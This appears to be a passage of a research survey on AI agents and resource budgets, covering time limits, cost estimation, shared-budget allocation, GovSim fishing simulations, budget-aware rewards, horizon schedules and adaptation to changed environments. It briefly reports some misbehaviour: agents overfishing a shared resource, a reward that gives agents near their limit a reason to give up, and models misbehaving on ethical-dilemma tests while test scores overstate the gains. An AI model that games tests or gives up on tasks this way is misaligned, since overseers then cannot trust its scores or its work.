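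### Watching the clock

Some tests give the model a numerical limit. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) measured how long models took to solve each problem without a time limit, then allowed them 75% of that time. The prompt stated the limit in seconds and described time as the most critical resource. The models could call a timer to see how many seconds had passed. The table shows results on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

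| Model | AIME: finished on time | AIME: used timer | GPQA: finished on time | GPQA: used timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 100% | 43.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 40% | 48.0% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 53.3% | 36.0% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.0% | 10% | 18.0% | 8% |
| TimelyLM-8B (trained with time limits) | 53.3% | 100% | 52.0% | 100% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer on every problem but was still late on two-thirds of the AIME problems, so it failed after noticing that time was running out. It may have misjudged how much reasoning remained, or judged correctly and kept going anyway. Qwen3-14B hardly ever checked, so it may not have noticed that time was running out. However, in the table, a model counts as using the timer even if it checked only once, possibly when it was already late. Some on-time answers are also probably luck, since a model that ignores the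 limit will sometimes finish sooner than it did before.

Ma and colleagues also tested how correctness-only training affects a model already trained to meet time limits. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on worked examples that met time limits, which raised its on-time rate from 30.0% to 46.7% on AIME, from 36% to 48% on GPQA and from 48% to 56% on an easier mathematics test. They then trained it with a reward for correctness alone, and the rates fell to 33.3%, 46% and 48%, respectively. The model lost most of its improvement on AIME and all of it on the easier mathematics test.

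This is fairly direct evidence that training can erode thrift when it doesn't reward thrift. Unlike the original model in the previous experiment, this one was thrifty to begin with. But the tests were small. The AIME percentages are consistent with a set of 30 problems, so the drop there would be only four problems.

Training with time limits instead raised the rates to 53.3%, 52% and 56%. The resulting model, TimelyLM-8B, learned to finish on time rather than to save time. A correct answer earned a bonus that grew with the share of the allowed time the model used, so finishing at the halfway point earned only 71% of the full bonus. A delivery robot rewarded the same way for using its battery would learn to finish each shift with little charge left. That would be fine if the company recharged it every night, but wasteful if unused charge carried over to the next day.

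### Estimating what a task will cost

An agent needs a rough estimate of the resources the rest of its task will require to decide whether to economize. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability separately in *BAGEN*. They recorded five models working without a budget, then replayed each recording to the same model. At each turn, they asked the model to predict a range for the resources it still needed or to declare the task impossible within a budget.

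The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), web-style search questions, software repairs and a warehouse simulation. In the warehouse simulation, the agent had to both predict and manage money, time and storage space, which affect one another. For example, holding more stock can raise sales but takes up storage space.

Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at predicting costs. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, although the paper is inconsistent about which measure of prediction this refers to. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often in the search tasks, at 75.8%, but its predicted ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 71.1%, and its ranges contained the true cost 36.5% of the time.

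In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. In attempts that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the attempt, when little of the budget was left to save.

The warnings were still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each attempt had stopped the first time the model declared it impossible. This would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed attempts, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are possible despite late recognition because a single early warning stops an attempt, even if the model would have become optimistic again a turn later. Savings were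 close to zero on the search tasks because most attempts ended before any warning.

Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the value of a success relative to the tokens saved. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts fail, each using 10,000 tokens. Halving the tokens used in those failures would save 200,000. If stopping early also loses three successes, it is still worthwhile if the saved tokens can complete more than three other tasks.

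Training improved some parts of this skill much more than others. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly predicted whether a Sokoban attempt would succeed 25.5% of the time before fine-tuning and about 90% afterwards. Its predicted ranges were harder to improve, containing the true cost 10.5% of the time at first and 47% after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Wider ranges could contain it over 90% of the time, but they were too vague to plan with. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning failed completely, because the model learned to call every task impossible or to give answers in an invalid format.

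The results were better in the warehouse, where a trained model's predicted ranges contained the true cost 78.5% of the time. But models trained on Sokoban kept only 17% or 36% of their score when tested on search questions, so an agent that has learned to predict its costs on one task may have to learn again for another.

All of these, including the late recognition of failure, are failures to estimate. Because the recorded attempts had no budget, the experiment can't show whether a model with better estimates would use fewer resources. DeepSeek-V3.2's lateness in the timer test suggests that such a model might not.

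### Six problems on one budget

Token use is harder to plan when several tasks share a budget. Suppose an agent has three easy problems that take 1,000 tokens each, two medium ones that take 3,000 each and a hard one that takes 9,000. With 18,000 tokens, it can solve all six in any order. With 3,600, it can solve the three easy ones, but only if it skips the others. If it starts with the hard problem, it runs out of tokens and solves nothing. It also solves nothing if it divides the tokens equally, because each problem gets only 600.

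In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built sets of this kind from mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning problems. They gave each model 20% or 80% of the resources it had used on the sets without a limit. The budget was in tokens in one setting and in computer actions in the other, with a running count of how many actions remained. They compared each model's score with that of an "oracle", which used the model's results on single problems to find the best way to divide the same budget.

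The oracle scored higher in 71 of 72 comparisons. In the token setting, it solved an average of 1.16 more problems per set of six. With a 20% budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 2.34 mathematics problems per set and its oracle solved 3.94. But Claude Opus 4.8 matched its oracle at 4.46 mathematics problems per set when it could use a computer.

These gaps probably exaggerate how badly the models allocate their budgets. The oracle allocates the budget using records of which problems the model solved and how much budget each solution used, and with only five runs at each budget level, some of those successes were lucky. Wang and colleagues also compared the models with an equal split of the budget, which beat three or four of the six models at the 80% level (the paper gives both counts). But the equal split also has an advantage that a real agent lacks, because it counts a problem as solved if any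 recorded attempt succeeded within a sixth of the budget. A problem that a model solves 30% of the time would have an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

The models' behavior gives better evidence. In the token setting, the six problems came in random order, yet under the tight budget each model used between 20.5% and 52.9% of its output on the first one, compared with an equal share of 16.7%. Every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets. The models seem to have used tokens on problems as they came, without saving enough for later ones.

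When the models could use a computer, the researchers examined why they failed on problems that the oracle would have chosen. With a tight budget, four of the six models most often failed because they spent the budget on other problems. With a looser budget, four models most often failed because they gave up after partial progress on a problem they had solved before. Four models made a real change of strategy in 38.5% to 63.4% of their runs, while GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 never did.

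The agents could see how many actions remained, so they didn't have to discover the shortage themselves. Using too many actions on one problem could come from a poor estimate of how many it needed or from failing to act on a good estimate. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but it did test a simple change in behavior by requiring three models to look briefly at every problem before taking a second action on any of them. In programming, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 2.60 to 4.10 and GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92. These were real runs without the oracle's advance knowledge, so they show that the models could solve more problems with the same budget.

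The rule worked less well elsewhere. For example, it lowered Hy-3's abstract reasoning score from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule helps in programming because tests quickly show whether a solution is promising, while a brief look at an abstract puzzle may reveal little.

### Harder problems and longer answers

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) argues that models learn to economize without being rewarded for it. The study gave models a table of trials with several variables and asked which two determined the outcome. With 3 variables there are 3 possible pairs, but with 16 there are 120. A model can test one pair at a time, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each trial rules out.

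Models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families mostly tested pairs one by one when there were few variables, and shifted toward elimination as the number grew. They used elimination less when the outcome depended on whether the two variables had the same value, because each trial then rules out fewer pairs. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote longer answers for problems with more variables or more trials. Hu and colleagues say that none of the models had been explicitly trained to use less computation, and conclude that the tendency to save it emerges by itself.

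The longer answers are weak evidence for this, since checking 120 pairs takes more tokens than checking 3 even if a model makes no effort to save tokens. The change of strategy is more interesting, because the models could have continued testing pairs. But elimination may be more likely to produce a correct answer on large problems, in which case a reward for correctness alone would favor it. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that long answers may reflect a model's limited ability to keep track of many possibilities, rather than a deliberate use of resources.

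Even if their conclusion is right, matching effort to difficulty is a different skill from obeying a limit. A model that uses 500 tokens on easy problems and 5,000 on hard ones matches its effort well, but it will exceed a 1,000-token limit on every hard problem. When problems share a budget, matching effort to difficulty can even be harmful. An agent that gives the most effort to the hardest problem will do well if tokens are unlimited, but it would solve nothing in the example with 3,600 tokens. Hu and colleagues did not limit the models' tokens, so their results are compatible with the failures that Li, Ma and Wang and their colleagues found.

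Training that rewards only correct answers can reinforce the first skill, because more effort on hard problems produces more correct answers. It reinforces the second only to the extent that a cutoff or discount factor penalizes long attempts.

### Fishing from the same lake

When several agents share a resource, an agent that saves may only leave more for the others. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied this with GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

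If the lake holds h tons of fish, the agents can catch h/2 in total without reducing next month's stock. Starting from a full lake, each agent can catch 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over the twelve months of a simulation. If each agent tries to catch 12 tons a month instead, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and the agents take the last fish in the third month, after catching 32 tons each.

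Most of the models available in 2024 did much worse than that. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53.3% of simulations. Many others never did, and several exhausted the resource almost immediately.

A group can overfish because its members don't foresee the consequences, or because each wants a larger share. Piatti and colleagues found evidence of both. When they asked models to choose a catch without group discussion, no model chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test made the resource last longer in the full simulation. Because the models had no one to bargain with in the test, these results point to poor foresight.

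In another test, every agent received a hint stating how much each could take before the stock would shrink. The hint was in effect a prompt to consider what would happen if everyone took more, and it extended survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues present it as a form of moral reasoning, but it also meant the agents didn't have to do the arithmetic themselves, so the improvement may come mostly from better foresight.

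In a test of conflict, a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to agree on a catch limit. Its instructions were to maximize its own profit without regard for the others. The share of simulations that lasted twelve months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and catches became much less equal. But the newcomer also knew nothing of the earlier discussions, which may explain part of the damage. In one successful run, it overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others explained the limit.

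*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with newer models added. Without the hint, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the lake for all twelve months in every run, while GPT-4o-mini exhausted it after one month in every run. With the hint, GPT-4o-mini lasted all twelve months and caught the maximum possible amount. Because it fished sustainably once it had the number, its main problem again appears to have been a lack of foresight rather than unwillingness to conserve.

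In mixed groups, agents that lacked foresight sometimes began to conserve after talking with the others. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents caught too much in the first month, then reduced its catch after the others proposed a limit. All of these groups lasted twelve months. Only one group in three lasted that long with two GPT-4o-mini agents, and none did with three or four. The agents can't talk until after the first catch, and by then a group with several careless members has already removed most of the fish.

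The same models behaved very differently when Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with household trash that the agents had to remove. The mathematics was equivalent, but nearly every model now kept the house livable for twelve months, including GPT-4o-mini when it was given no hint. Curvo and colleagues suggest that models may be more averse to losses than attracted by gains, and note that some groups discussed taking turns, as people do with chores. If so, the models had already learned a suitable habit from their training text but didn't apply it to fishing.

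None of these models had learned to fish in an overstocked lake, so the simulations don't show what training in abundance does. They do suggest that the remedy for overusing a shared resource depends on the cause. If delivery robots sharing one charging station run short of power because none of them can work out a sustainable share, the company can tell them the number. If some robots have the number and take more anyway, the company will have to enforce a quota.

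## Varying horizons, budgets and hazards during training

Engineers who know that the delivery robot will carry glass can put some breakable parcels in its simulator. Gentle driving then brings more reward in some episodes and less in others, so the robot can learn when to use it. OpenAI's simulated user and Shi and colleagues' unanswerable problems created mixtures of this kind. A mixture works only if the robot can tell the two kinds of episode apart, encounters enough of the rarer kind, and gets no reward for driving gently with books.

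### When a mixture teaches the right habit

If fast driving breaks 60% of glass boxes, as before, the fast robot loses 20 points in a ten-minute episode with glass but earns 10 with books. The gentle robot earns 7 either way.

If the boxes have labels, the best policy is to drive gently with glass and fast with books, however rare glass is. If the boxes look alike and the robot can't detect breakages, it has to use the same speed for both. With a share q of glass episodes, the average rewards are:

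fast: 10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q

gentle: 7

Gentle driving is better only when more than 10% of episodes contain glass. If 5% do, the robot learns to break the glass, and if 20% do, it learns to drive slowly with books. More training doesn't help in either case.

A label makes the right policy possible, but the robot still has to learn it. If 1% of episodes contain glass and the robot drives gently in 1% of those, only one episode in 10,000 combines the two. Episodes without glass penalize gentle driving, and some of that effect carries over to episodes with glass because the weights are shared. Engineers can reduce this problem by including glass in training far more often than it appears in the real job, which doesn't change the best policy if the labels are clear.

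An agent rewarded for a behavior in every situation learns the behavior but not when to use it. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) evaluated a length penalty on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding facts by searching. The penalty cut an agent's average number of turns from 5.41 to 4.66, but its success rate fell from 29.5% to 22.6%. The penalty shortened responses to easy and hard questions alike. One version of the paper's own method shortened responses to easy questions as much as the penalty did but slightly lengthened those to hard ones, and the success rate rose to 30.7%.

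### Practice with many budgets

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can learn when to save by training with varied budgets. They trained Qwen3.5 models with four and nine billion parameters on AppWorld, the set of simulated phone apps, and on BabyAI, a grid world that the agent navigates through text. Each episode used one of six budgets, drawn at random. The prompt stated the budget, and the environment reported how much was left after every turn.

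| Resource | Model | Training budgets |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld steps | 9B | 10, 15, 18, 22, 25, 29 |
| AppWorld steps | 4B | 10, 15, 17, 20, 24, 26 |
| AppWorld API calls | 9B | 10, 15, 18, 22, 26, 29 |
| AppWorld API calls | 4B | 13, 15, 17, 19, 22, 25 |
| AppWorld tokens | 9B | 896, 1,408, 1,856, 2,432, 3,136, 3,904 |
| AppWorld tokens | 4B | 1,452, 2,073, 2,489, 3,066, 4,264, 5,186 |
| BabyAI turns | Both | 5, 7, 11, 16, 23, 34 |

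A step is one turn, in which the agent can run a block of code containing several API calls (requests to an app). Lamb and colleagues trained a separate policy for each resource. They set the AppWorld budgets by measuring how much of each resource a model used when trained only on task success. The smallest budget was enough for about 1% of that model's attempts, and the largest was enough for about 90%.

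They compared ten rewards that depend on the budget. In the formulas below, R is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and c is the amount used divided by the budget. The expression 1[c > 1] is 1 if the agent overspends and 0 otherwise, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and x₊ is the larger of x and 0. The last column shows how far each reward's success rate within budget fell below the best rate at the same budget, averaged over all AppWorld and BabyAI experiments.

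| Reward | Formula | Reward for a success at c = 1.5 | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | R − Λ·1[c > 1] − ½·min((c − 1)₊, 1) | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.92 |
| Gate | R·1[c ≤ 1] | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, c/2) | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2(c − 1)₊) | 0.54 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.27 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | R·exp(−2(c − 1)₊) | 0.37 | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | R·1[c ≤ 1] − 1[c > 1] | −1 | 6.00 |
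| Rate | R − Λ·1[c > 1] | 0 to 1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | R, with the attempt stopped at the budget | Cannot occur | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | R − ½·min((c − 1)₊, 1) | 0.75 | 14.01 |

Λ is a penalty for overspending that the algorithm adjusts separately for each budget. It starts at zero, rises when more than 5% of attempts at that budget overspend, and falls when fewer do. Its maximum is 1 under Rate and ½ under Dual.

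Dual's two penalties affect training in different situations. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task with the same budget. If all eight exceed the budget, Rate subtracts the same amount from each, so it doesn't favor the ones that used less. Dual also subtracts 0.1 from an attempt at 1.2 times the budget and 0.4 from one at 1.8 times, so training still favors using less.

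Gate did better than Trunc, even though neither rewards a success over budget. Lamb and colleagues point out that Gate lets the agent overspend and miss the reward, so training can discourage overspending. Under Trunc, no rollout contains overspending. Gate-Neg generally led to the best compliance (the share of attempts that end within budget without a cutoff), but it also reduced success somewhat. It gives a higher reward for failing within budget than for succeeding over budget, so an agent near its limit has a reason to give up.

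Simply stating the budget had little effect. With 36 steps allowed, the untrained models completed only 37% (9B) and 19% (4B) of tasks within budget. The models trained on task success alone saw the same budget messages throughout training but were not rewarded for responding to them, and they used about the same amount whatever the budget. With the better budget rewards, models used fewer steps and tokens when the budget was smaller, though their API calls depended more on task difficulty.

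Lamb and colleagues also tested the AppWorld models on budgets that were absent from training. For the nine-billion-parameter model, these ranged from 4 to 36 steps and from 6 to 36 API calls, beyond the training range at both ends. The new token budgets all fell between training values. The stronger rewards kept their advantage in both success within budget and compliance, although no method complied perfectly in every setting. Three of the budget-trained models made more API calls per step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 calls per step with 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32, a budget absent from training. The model trained on task success alone made about one call per step throughout.

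The advantage also persisted on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks involving email and calendars. The ASTRA budgets ranged from 2 to 14 steps, so most were tighter than any in training. This is good evidence of immediate transfer, since the models adjusted without training on the new tasks.

However, only the amounts and tasks were new. Each model was still tested with the resource it had trained on, a similar prompt and the same programming interface. An agent that saves steps by putting several API calls in one block doesn't make fewer of them. The prompts also advised the models to batch calls, and the experiments can't separate the effect of that advice from the effect of training. Most comparisons used a single training run, so the small gaps between the best rewards aren't a good reason to choose one over another.

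### Lengthening the horizon during training

Developers can vary the time horizon in the same way, but they more often start with a short one and lengthen it. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with the discount factor. They trained DQN agents on five Atari games and updated γ after every 250,000 steps:

γ_new = 1 − 0.98(1 − γ_old)

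Each update lengthens the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), by about 2%. Since γ reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, it must have started near 0.95, so the effective horizon grew from about 20 steps to 100.

Agents whose discount factor γ rose during training averaged 13,031 on Q-bert, compared with 7,960 for agents trained at γ = 0.99 throughout. Their average scores were also 18% higher on Enduro and 12% higher on Beam Rider, but slightly lower on Breakout. François-Lavet and colleagues attribute the gains to more stable learning at low γ. When they let γ rise past 0.99, the value estimates became far too high and scores dropped sharply.

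On Seaquest, the average also rose, from 4,072 to 6,095, but the gain came from two runs that scored above 11,000. The other three scored 2,570, 2,575 and 2,583, lower than any run with a constant γ. François-Lavet and colleagues warn that a low γ reduces exploration and can trap an agent in a strategy that is only locally best. The three nearly identical scores suggest that those agents had settled on the same strategy and kept it after γ reached 0.99. In a separate demonstration, an agent escaped such a trap when the researchers made it explore more. The three low-scoring runs are the most direct evidence here that habits learned under a short horizon can persist after the horizon lengthens, though they all come from one game.

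For language models, developers usually lengthen the limit on turns. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, introduced a schedule called ScalingInter-RL, which starts with few turns so that the agent masters basic skills, then allows more so that it can explore. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) proposes a similar curriculum for agents that use websites. If K is the limit at training step t, the two schedules are:

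ScalingInter-RL: K = min(K_min + δt, K_max)

*Thinking vs. Doing*: K = min(K_min·(⌊t/T⌋ + 1), K_max)

ScalingInter-RL raises the limit by a fixed amount δ per training step, while the web curriculum raises it to the next multiple of its starting value every T steps. Both schedules are meant to prevent the waste that a high limit causes early in training. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with a high limit from the start quickly collapsed in Xi and colleagues' experiments, and that web agents with a fixed limit of 30 used their early steps unproductively. Xi and colleagues report an average gain of 33.65 points for models trained with their system, but that figure includes the effect of reinforcement learning itself, so it doesn't measure what the schedule added.

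Both schedules keep raising the limit until it reaches a maximum that someone chose in advance. Zhang and colleagues found that success on AppWorld stopped improving beyond a certain limit, while the cost kept growing. Their controller instead sets the limit from the agent's own successes:

K_next = (1 − α)·K + α·(P90 + Δ)

P90 is the number of turns within which 90% of recent successes finished, Δ adds room to explore, and α sets how fast the limit adjusts. For example, if P90 is 22, Δ is 5 and α is 0.1, a limit of 50 falls to 47.7 at the next update. The controller settled in the range where success had leveled off, whether it started from a limit of 10 or 50. It achieved the best success rates with both model sizes tested and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step.

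This is efficient for tasks with a clear finish, but it could be a poor way to teach patience, because the controller learns only from successes that fit within the current limit. Waiting for the porter is the better choice only in shifts longer than 32 minutes, so a robot's successes in ten-minute episodes would give the controller no evidence that a much longer episode could be worthwhile.

A fixed schedule that lengthens episodes would eventually reach 32 minutes, but every earlier stage would penalize the wait. If those stages left the robot completing the wait only once in 390,000 attempts, the longer episodes would come too late to help. Engineers could avoid this by mixing short and long shifts from the start and showing the robot each shift's length. The language-model studies measured task success, so they don't show whether their agents kept any impatience from the early stages.

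### Training in one environment and testing in another

Developers can't train agents under every condition they will face, so it matters how well training in one environment carries over to others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models in one environment at a time and tested them in four others. The table gives the score changes, in points, for the seven-billion-parameter model.

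| Training environment | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions by searching) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a text game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Skills carried over well within an environment. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The average gain between environments was only 3.4 points, and some of the largest changes depended on what the environments shared. For example, training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request.

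Training on BabyAI lowered the same model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's dependence on BabyAI's list of valid actions at every step, which WebShop doesn't provide. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, since the same training raised the three-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

A model trained first on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly higher than a model trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed. Engineers may therefore be able to add new training conditions later without the agent losing much of what it already learned.

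When Xi and colleagues had another model classify the trained agents' failures, however, more than 10% in every environment involved "confirmation bias", in which the agent was overconfident and did not check its work. They did not report the same breakdown for the models before training, so training may not have caused the bias.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters on WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. When the model had first practiced on worked examples, training it in one environment lowered its score in every other one, by about 4 points on average, whereas Xi and colleagues had mostly found gains. Those examples covered three of the four environments, so the model had more existing skill to lose than Xi and colleagues' models did.

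Training on SciWorld and Sokoban preserved other skills best, and training on ALFWorld preserved them worst. Liu and colleagues identified two predictors of this: how much information the agent has to read at each step, and how much planning the task takes. ALFWorld's descriptions averaged 1,572 characters, compared with 2,851 to 3,114 in the other three environments. WebShop had long descriptions but needed less planning, averaging 34 steps compared with 42 to 44 in the others. Realism didn't explain the ranking, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld simulates a home.

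Four environments are too few to establish a rule, so Liu and colleagues tested one of the predictors directly. They added irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the training rollouts. For a model trained on Sokoban without the worked examples, this raised the WebShop score from 15.0% to 24.8%. It helped on average in the other combinations they tried, though some individual scores fell. An agent given irrelevant details must work out which information matters, as a robot must to notice a "fragile" label.

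After ALFWorld training, a model that reasoned step by step scored 30.5% on WebShop, compared with 1.0% for one that trained and acted without reasoning. On ALFWorld itself, reasoning made much less difference, and one version did slightly better without it. The worked examples helped the model keep its skills in the environments they covered but made it more likely to lose others. With the examples, WebShop training lowered the Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the score hardly changed without them.

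### When easier training works better

Matching training as closely as possible to a new regime isn't always the best way to prepare an agent for it. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents on 60 variations of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In many of them, random noise changed what happened after each move, so the game could jump to a position the normal rules wouldn't allow. They trained some agents with the noise and others without it, then tested both groups with it.

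In several games, agents trained without noise scored higher. The same happened with some meaningful changes to the games, such as ghosts that could teleport. The effect's name comes from tennis, where a player may learn the basic strokes better indoors, away from the wind.

The effect depended on how much the two groups' exploration overlapped. When both had mostly tried the same actions in the same situations, agents trained without noise usually did as well as or better than those trained in the test conditions. When their experiences differed more, the agents trained in the test conditions tended to do better. Bono and colleagues compare the second case to a player who has never faced a smash and so doesn't know how to return one.

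This limits how far the result applies to behaviors that were never rewarded in training. The delivery robot might learn its routes faster in an empty building and still cope with crowds. But in a simulator where nothing breaks, it has no reason to learn to drive gently. The main experiments also used small games and agents that stored a separate value for every action in every situation, so the effect may be weaker in large neural networks.

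### Teaching reasons as well as cases

Budgets are easy to vary because each is a number, but hazards are harder because no simulator can include every file, server or message that an agent could damage. Developers might instead teach a model why some actions are harmful and rely on the model to recognize new cases.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The training carried over to a test of fictional dilemmas in which the model itself had to act, and its misbehavior there fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to act and why.

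Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but it didn't improve the results of separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test score could have concluded that this training had made the model better behaved overall. GPT-5.3-Codex showed a similar gap between its results on two tests of preserving a user's work.

Training on reasons may still generalize less widely than these results suggest. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because advice can carry over to more situations than direct practice does and still fail in many others.

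Kutasov and colleagues also studied ethical conduct, for which pretraining supplies plenty of relevant reasons. Thrift may depend more on practice, because a model can understand why it should stay under 1,000 tokens and still not know how long its answer will be. For a coding agent that might delete someone's files, developers could train on both reasons for caution and some realistic cases, then test the agent on hazards that appeared in neither.

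## Adapting after deployment

An agent unprepared for a regime change can still adapt, but it must complete four steps. Suppose the delivery robot starts a shift of glassware at full speed. It must encounter *evidence* of the change, such as a broken box that it can detect. It must then *recognize* that the job has changed, *revise* its driving, and *keep* the revision when the next shift begins. If the robot completes each step 80% of the time, it will drive gently on the next shift only 41% of the time.

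### Evidence that never reaches the agent

An agent may get no evidence of a new opportunity, whereas a new hazard usually causes failures. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, trained agents in a small grid maze with a pool of deadly lava along one side, then made the lava harmless. This opened a shorter path to the goal, but the old path still worked. PPO took about 139,000 steps to adapt. DreamerV2, which trains its policy entirely on experience imagined by its learned model, had not found the shortcut after 2.5 million steps. Its model still predicted that lava was deadly, so the agent avoided the lava and never collected the data that would have corrected the model.

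An agent can fail to learn patience in the same way. If the delivery robot's shifts become long enough to make waiting for the porter worthwhile, its usual route works as well as before, so nothing prompts it to try the side door.

Language agents may also stop gathering information too early. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested five models on a grid game in which an agent collects keys, avoids spreading hazards and can spend energy to see further. Conditions changed every 25 steps. The stronger models spent energy on information mostly in their earliest steps and then almost stopped, so they gathered much of it before the first change. The experiment doesn't show whether looking again later would have been worth the energy.

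### Noticing that a rule has changed

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice a change in a hidden rule. The agent sees cases described by several numbers and chooses one of four responses, from mild to strong. The rule determines which numbers matter and in which direction. Before each batch of cases, the agent can invent test cases and see how well each response would have worked. Partway through, without announcement, one relevant number stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect.

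Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the eight models, scoring 67 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones score 100. Six models had clearly learned something about the original rule. Their scores fell by an average of 27 points right after the change, and by the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

Requiring tests before every batch raised the average number of distinct tests from 34 to 54, but the average score fell by 2 points. Repeating an old test may be more useful than inventing a new one, because a different result directly reveals a change. Within each model, agents tended to identify the change better in episodes where they repeated more tests, although the correlation was modest at 0.37. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one test per episode on average, and in 66% of its episodes it described the rule identically before and after the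 change.

Agents missed reversals more often than replacements. In 17.7% of episodes, they identified the replacement but missed the reversal, while in 4.1% they identified the reversal but missed the replacement. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it has the direction right both before and after the reversal.

This is discouraging for agents' chances of learning patience, caution and saving, because a change in conditions typically reverses the value of these behaviors. For the robot, driving slowly used to lose parcels but now protects them. If the same pattern holds, the robot might learn what a new warning light means more easily than it learns that slowness has become an advantage. However, the agents in this experiment had learned the original rule in context only minutes earlier, so the results don't show how hard it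 is to reverse a habit stored in the weights.

### Recognizing a change without revising the plan

In command-line work, agents often see that something is wrong and still fail to change their approach. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Successful Strategies Fail* with a system called AGNI. It takes a task a model has solved, finds an assumption the solution relied on, such as that a directory is writable, and changes the environment to make the assumption false. The instruction and the scoring stay the same, and AGNI keeps the altered task only if a model can still solve it.

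When tasks were altered, average success across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. A model's success on the original tasks poorly predicted how well it adapted. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks and 61.9% of the altered ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89.4% and 74.2%.

The agents encountered the changed component in more than 90% of attempts. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized a change in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often retried what had just failed. The comparison probably favors GPT-5.5, because AGNI kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve and used GPT-5.5 to label the transcripts.

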